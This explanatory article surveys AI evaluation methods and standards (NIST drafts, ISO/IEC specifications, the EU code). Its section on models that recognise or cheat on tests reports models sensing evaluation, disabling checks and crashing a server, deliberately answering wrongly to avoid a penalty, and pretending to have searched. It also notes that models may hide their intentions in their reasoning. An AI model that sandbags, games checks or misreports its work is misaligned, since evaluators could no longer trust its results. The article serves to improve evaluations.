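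Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If an evaluator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

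Kaur, who works at a security company, argues that skilled red-teaming can provide more evidence per attempt than passive prompting if its attacks separate safe models from unsafe ones. An attack that works equally well on both provides no evidence about which kind the tester has, however high its success rate. If an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive prompts do when the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and nobody has a good way to measure such success rates for the rarest dangers.

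### Predicting behaviour in use

The most direct way to check an evaluation's predictions is to write them down before release and compare them with what happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one written by a new model. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed the predictions before looking at the real results.

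When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing sets of challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of such cases. Predicting the actual rates was harder, and overall the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. Even so, a sample of a million conversations would probably miss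 a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

Some dangers depend on how much a model helps people, such as whether it gives a novice meaningful help in making a weapon. Researchers can study this with a randomised trial that compares a group given access to AI with a group without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, based on construct, internal, external and statistical validity, plus transparency. For example, researchers should keep the model version fixed and check that the control group isn't secretly using AI. For new claims about AI's impact, the guidelines require p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

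The guidelines borrow from fields with long experience of trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies. They are also hard for small teams to follow, and a model may be out of date by the time a careful trial ends.

### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

All of these methods are less informative if models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The rates for simulated conversations were much closer to the rate for real ones.

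A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it during the test or act on it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Even these rates are a serious problem for tests that try to catch a model misbehaving. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports detecting this awareness in the internal activity of all six open-weight models it studied. In the Olmo family, it was already present after basic training and became stronger with fine-tuning, so safety training alone doesn't explain it.

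Detectability could become a routine quality measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how well models recognise tests and how easy each benchmark is to recognise as a test. Designers could use the tool to find and remove giveaways before relying on a test.

Cheating is easier to observe. NIST defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. In its own logs, NIST found models looking up answers online, disabling checks in code and crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended security flaw. Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs for two public benchmarks and 4.8% for an internal cybersecurity benchmark, and NIST treats these figures as lower bounds. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported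 that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the British institute's cybersecurity tests had tried to get around the rules.

Evaluators therefore increasingly read the logs, which record a model's actions and often its reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores can be too high or too low. A scoring bug had understated one Claude model's result on a set of software tasks by 16%. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, errors and ambiguities had understated by nearly 50% the rate at which leading agents succeed five times out of five.

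Nobody can read every log of a large evaluation. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling runs of different lengths, runs that hit errors or limits, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Since spot checks can miss rare cheating, NIST also suggests using AI tools to search the logs. Those tools make mistakes too, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. A log with no sign of cheating is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that the model didn't cheat.

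### When the criteria conflict

An evaluation can't satisfy all of these criteria at once. Princeton University lists the design principles in NIST's draft guide as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, and these often conflict. A common set-up makes scores easy to compare but may understate what some models can do. If the set-up is tailored to each model, a difference in scores may partly reflect how hard the testers tried. A buyer choosing between products will usually want the common set-up, but tests for dangerous capabilities should prioritise elicitation.

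Secrecy protects a test but makes it harder to check. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, this reduces the risk that test questions end up in training data and inflate the scores. However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, and outside researchers were the ones who found the faulty tasks in τ-bench.

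Realism also has drawbacks. OpenAI's best forecasts used private conversations that independent testers can't obtain. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat data instead, the typical error in the predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The most realistic test of an agent would let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it could cause the damage that the testers want to prevent.

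## Which standards for AI evaluations exist, and what do they require?

Of the nine main documents on how to evaluate AI, four are finished and five are still drafts or projects. The newest is a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, on which NIST requested comments in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ISO and IEC published *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) in July and are still working on *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026) and *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*.

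| Document | Latest status | Scope | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | No |
| NIST AI 200-2 ("TEVV-Athlon") | Draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October | Customised assessments of any kind of AI system | No |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February | How much AI helps people do a task | No |
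| The Network's best practice guide | Complete, July 2026 | Automated tests that use existing benchmarks | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published, November 2025 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Second final draft, February 2026 | Verification and validation | Not yet published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Early development, June 2026 | Quality and safety of text-based generative AI | Not yet published |
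| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Published, July 2026 | Matching benchmarks to a system's complexity and use | No, contains no requirements |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3 | Published, July 2025 | Evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary, but linked to duties under the EU's AI Act |

A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, which a company must meet to claim that it conforms. ISO uses this form for subjects that are still developing technically. A technical report (TR) only provides information.

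NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-2, since the Network was still citing the January draft in July. ISO/IEC sent the final draft of TS 42119-3 back to the committee in October 2025 and registered a second final draft in February 2026, although MLCommons announced that the specification had reached the publication stage.

### The procedure that NIST and the Network share

NIST's draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The Network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on the first two parts and adds advice for independent testers, especially on elicitation.

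Testers first write down why they are doing the evaluation, for example to compare several models or to assess the risk that criminals will use one for cyberattacks. NIST also wants them to record how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They then define the construct, which is what they intend to measure, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately where they can. A single score for skill in graduate-level science, for example, could hide that a model is strong in physics and weak in chemistry.

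The Network then tells testers to search for existing benchmarks and read some of the questions themselves. They should record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related to it, or predicts a real-world outcome. They should also check that it has enough questions, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the questions are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. A human baseline helps testers interpret scores, since 10% could be poor or impressive depending on the task. The Network expects testers to justify automatic grading, because those who have already chosen to automate may drift towards testing abilities that a machine can easily mark.

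Testers then design the protocol, which fixes the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rules. An average score describes typical performance, but a risk assessment may need the worst case. Testers should record whether they turned off the model's safeguards and which jailbreaks they tried. Smith reports that NIST considers whether to give the model internet access an especially important choice, because the model may look up the answers. The Network also recommends preregistration, in which testers get their planned experiments and a draft report approved before they start working with the model.

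After elicitation, testers do a few small runs to catch mistakes before the full run. They keep complete logs for the tested model and any AI judge, and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on input length, or with its weights stored at lower precision, which may change its abilities. Setting the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero does not guarantee identical answers, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

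Debugging continues throughout. Testers check transcripts, especially those of failed runs, for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. They also look for cheating and report any case where the model mentions that it is being tested. They compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean the provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

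### Why testers keep some questions back

For elicitation, the Network suggests dividing the test questions into three sets that do not overlap:

- 2 to 5 questions for exploration, which testers use to see how the model behaves
- 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, on which they try out prompts and settings
- 20 to 30% for the final score, which they do not look at until tuning is over

An evaluator might split a 200-question benchmark into sets of 5, 145 and 50. The Network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

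Choosing a prompt by its score on the same questions used for the reported result inflates that result even when the prompt makes no difference. Suppose that a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and that the model's true success rate is 60% with every prompt. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the tester would report about 73%. The winning prompt would score about 60% on new questions. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because the same questions tend to be hard whatever the prompt, but it grows with the number of prompts tried.

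Splitting the questions also makes the final score less precise. If the model scores 80% on the 50 final questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either side, compared with 5.5 points if all 200 were used. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions available for exploration and tuning matters more than their share of the total. A tester with many thousands of questions can therefore keep far more than 30% for the final score.

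### How ISO/IEC adapts software testing

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series describes how to test software of any kind. It covers test processes at three levels (the organisation, the management of testing and the tests themselves) and provides templates for test documents and techniques for designing tests. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 explains how testers should apply the series to AI and what they need to add.

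Testers first list the risks, then choose tests based on them. For example, a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications might worry that the economy will change and that new applicants will no longer resemble the people in the training data. If such a change makes the model perform worse, ISO/IEC calls it "concept drift", and the bank would plan tests for it. Other tests specific to AI check the quality of the data or the model's robustness. ISO/IEC notes that the "ground truth" in a data set, the labels that testers treat as correct, may not match reality. The faulty answer key in τ-bench is an example.

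Starting from a list of risks works better for a system with a known purpose than for a general-purpose model. The amount of testing could also depend on the stakes. ISO/IEC TR 42106 compares two systems that estimate people's disposable income: a simple statistical model used to target adverts and a large neural network used to decide on housing loans. It examines whether existing frameworks could support different target values for such systems, and identifies gaps in those frameworks. The report includes three case examples, one on generating clinical pathways, but does not specify which values to use.

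The planned TS 42119-8 is closer to the concerns that Apollo raised in 2024. It will cover safety, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and MLCommons, a contributor, says it addresses what makes a benchmark useful. Singapore proposed it, and the ISO/IEC committee on AI considered the proposal in April at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The specification will cover only systems with text input and output, so it may be of little help with agents that operate a computer.

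### What the EU code asks, and of whom

The EU code is the only document in the table with a direct link to binding law. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk". According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as a leaked answer.

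Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but either way the AI Act requires them to evaluate these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and companies that do not sign must show this by other means. The chapter places no duties on independent testers or on businesses that only use a chatbot.

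These criteria describe a good evaluation but do not explain how to run one. The NIST and Network guides could help a company meet them. For example, complete logs make an evaluation easier to reproduce, and checking whether the model showed signs of recognising the test is relevant to external validity. But a company could follow the whole Network guide and still do only part of what the code requires, because the guide omits several kinds of test that matter for systemic risk.

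### What the documents leave out

The Network limits its guide to automated tests, mostly of capabilities. The guide excludes propensity tests, agent tests, safeguard tests, expert assessments of professional-level skills and studies of "human uplift" (how much AI improves people's performance). It also does not explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. The Network chose automated tests because new testing firms will probably run them first, and says it may cover other kinds later. Its members discussed open problems in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

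Safety decisions depend heavily on topics the guide excludes. Before releasing a model, a company may need to know whether the model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack, whether its safeguards would stop a determined user, and whether it would deceive people without being asked to. The company also needs to decide which results are bad enough to delay the release, but the guide gives no thresholds.

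Other documents fill some of these gaps. AI 800-2 applies to agents as well as language models, and its third part covers analysis and reporting. NIST's November draft is about human uplift, for which the Network could only refer testers to suggestions from RAND, a research institute. ISO/IEC's TS 42119-7 gives guidance on red-teaming. But the Network refers readers to no other guidance on propensity tests, and none of the nine documents is mainly about them. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation.

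Organisations that want to design their own assessment can use the TEVV-Athlon draft. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first states its objectives and decides what to measure. It then runs the AI system through a set of "events" to collect that data, and interprets the results. Because each organisation chooses what to measure, the method is useful for many kinds of AI, but results from two organisations may not be comparable.

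Cost is another problem. The Network says it is still an open question which steps a small testing firm should prioritise if it cannot afford them all, and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

### Comments on the NIST draft

Eighteen civil-society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology, commented on AI 800-2 in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They supported the project but argued that an evaluation can follow the guidance well and still miss the most important harms.

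NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses because of race. It concluded that the highest-stakes choices come at the start, when testers decide what to measure. The groups therefore want NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment. One is disparate treatment, in which a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race or religion. The other is disparate impact, in which the outcomes are worse for one group. The groups also want new benchmarks in these areas, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

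Two of NFHA's findings apply to almost any evaluation. Manual checks of the raw data revealed invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also found that a test that relies on an AI judge can stop working if the judge's provider withdraws it, so testers need a plan for replacing the judge. Some of the letter's other requests are harder to fit into the draft. For example, the groups want certain assessments to be mandatory, but NIST is writing voluntary guidance.

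Researchers at Princeton University approved of the structure of NIST's draft but wanted reliability added as a fifth design principle. They objected that the draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and wanted repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. They also wanted NIST to warn that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

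The Princeton researchers' other main request concerned the release of transcripts, which they consider a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. NIST's draft lists it as an emerging practice. When the researchers searched transcripts of simulated customer-service conversations for broken rules, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

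NIST has not publicly answered either group, and said in January that it did not plan to publish the comments. The Network's guide partly addresses the Princeton criticism. It refers readers to the researchers' study and recommends several attempts per question, but the stated reason for repeating questions is still to reduce and measure uncertainty.

### When to standardise

People who want standards soon can point out that governments are already regulating and using AI before the science of evaluating it is settled. The AI Act requires standardised protocols, and NFHA notes that US housing authorities, courts and benefits agencies are using AI models, often without a good way to evaluate them. MLCommons argues that standards set a minimum level of practice and let a start-up use the same methods as a large company, though it has a stake in them because TS 42119-2 cites its benchmarks as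 examples. Without agreed tests for auditors, a developer can also choose whichever method makes its model look safest.

The case for waiting is that a standard can spread a poor method and make it hard to replace. NFHA warns that developers often optimise their models for whatever an evaluation framework measures, so the models may fall short on whatever it leaves out. Corporate Compliance Insights adds that a passing score can create false confidence. Methods have also changed quickly. A standard based on Apollo's 2024 post would have barely covered models that recognise tests or cheat on them, and the Network now tells testers to check for both.

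Formal standards take a long time to write, which is a reason to start early, but mistakes in them also take a long time to fix. NIST is trying to speed up the process with "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can develop further. It chose testing and documentation as the first two topics, and its TEVV outline is part of this work.

I think there is a strong case for standardizing basic procedure early, but a weak one for standardizing specific benchmarks and thresholds. In five years, testers will still need to keep logs, report uncertainty and set aside questions for the final test, whatever the models can do by then. But a benchmark becomes useless for comparing the best models once they all score near the top. NIST and the Network have mostly kept to procedure, and both can revise their guides fairly easily. ISO normally reviews a technical specification within three years,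 which is a long time in AI.
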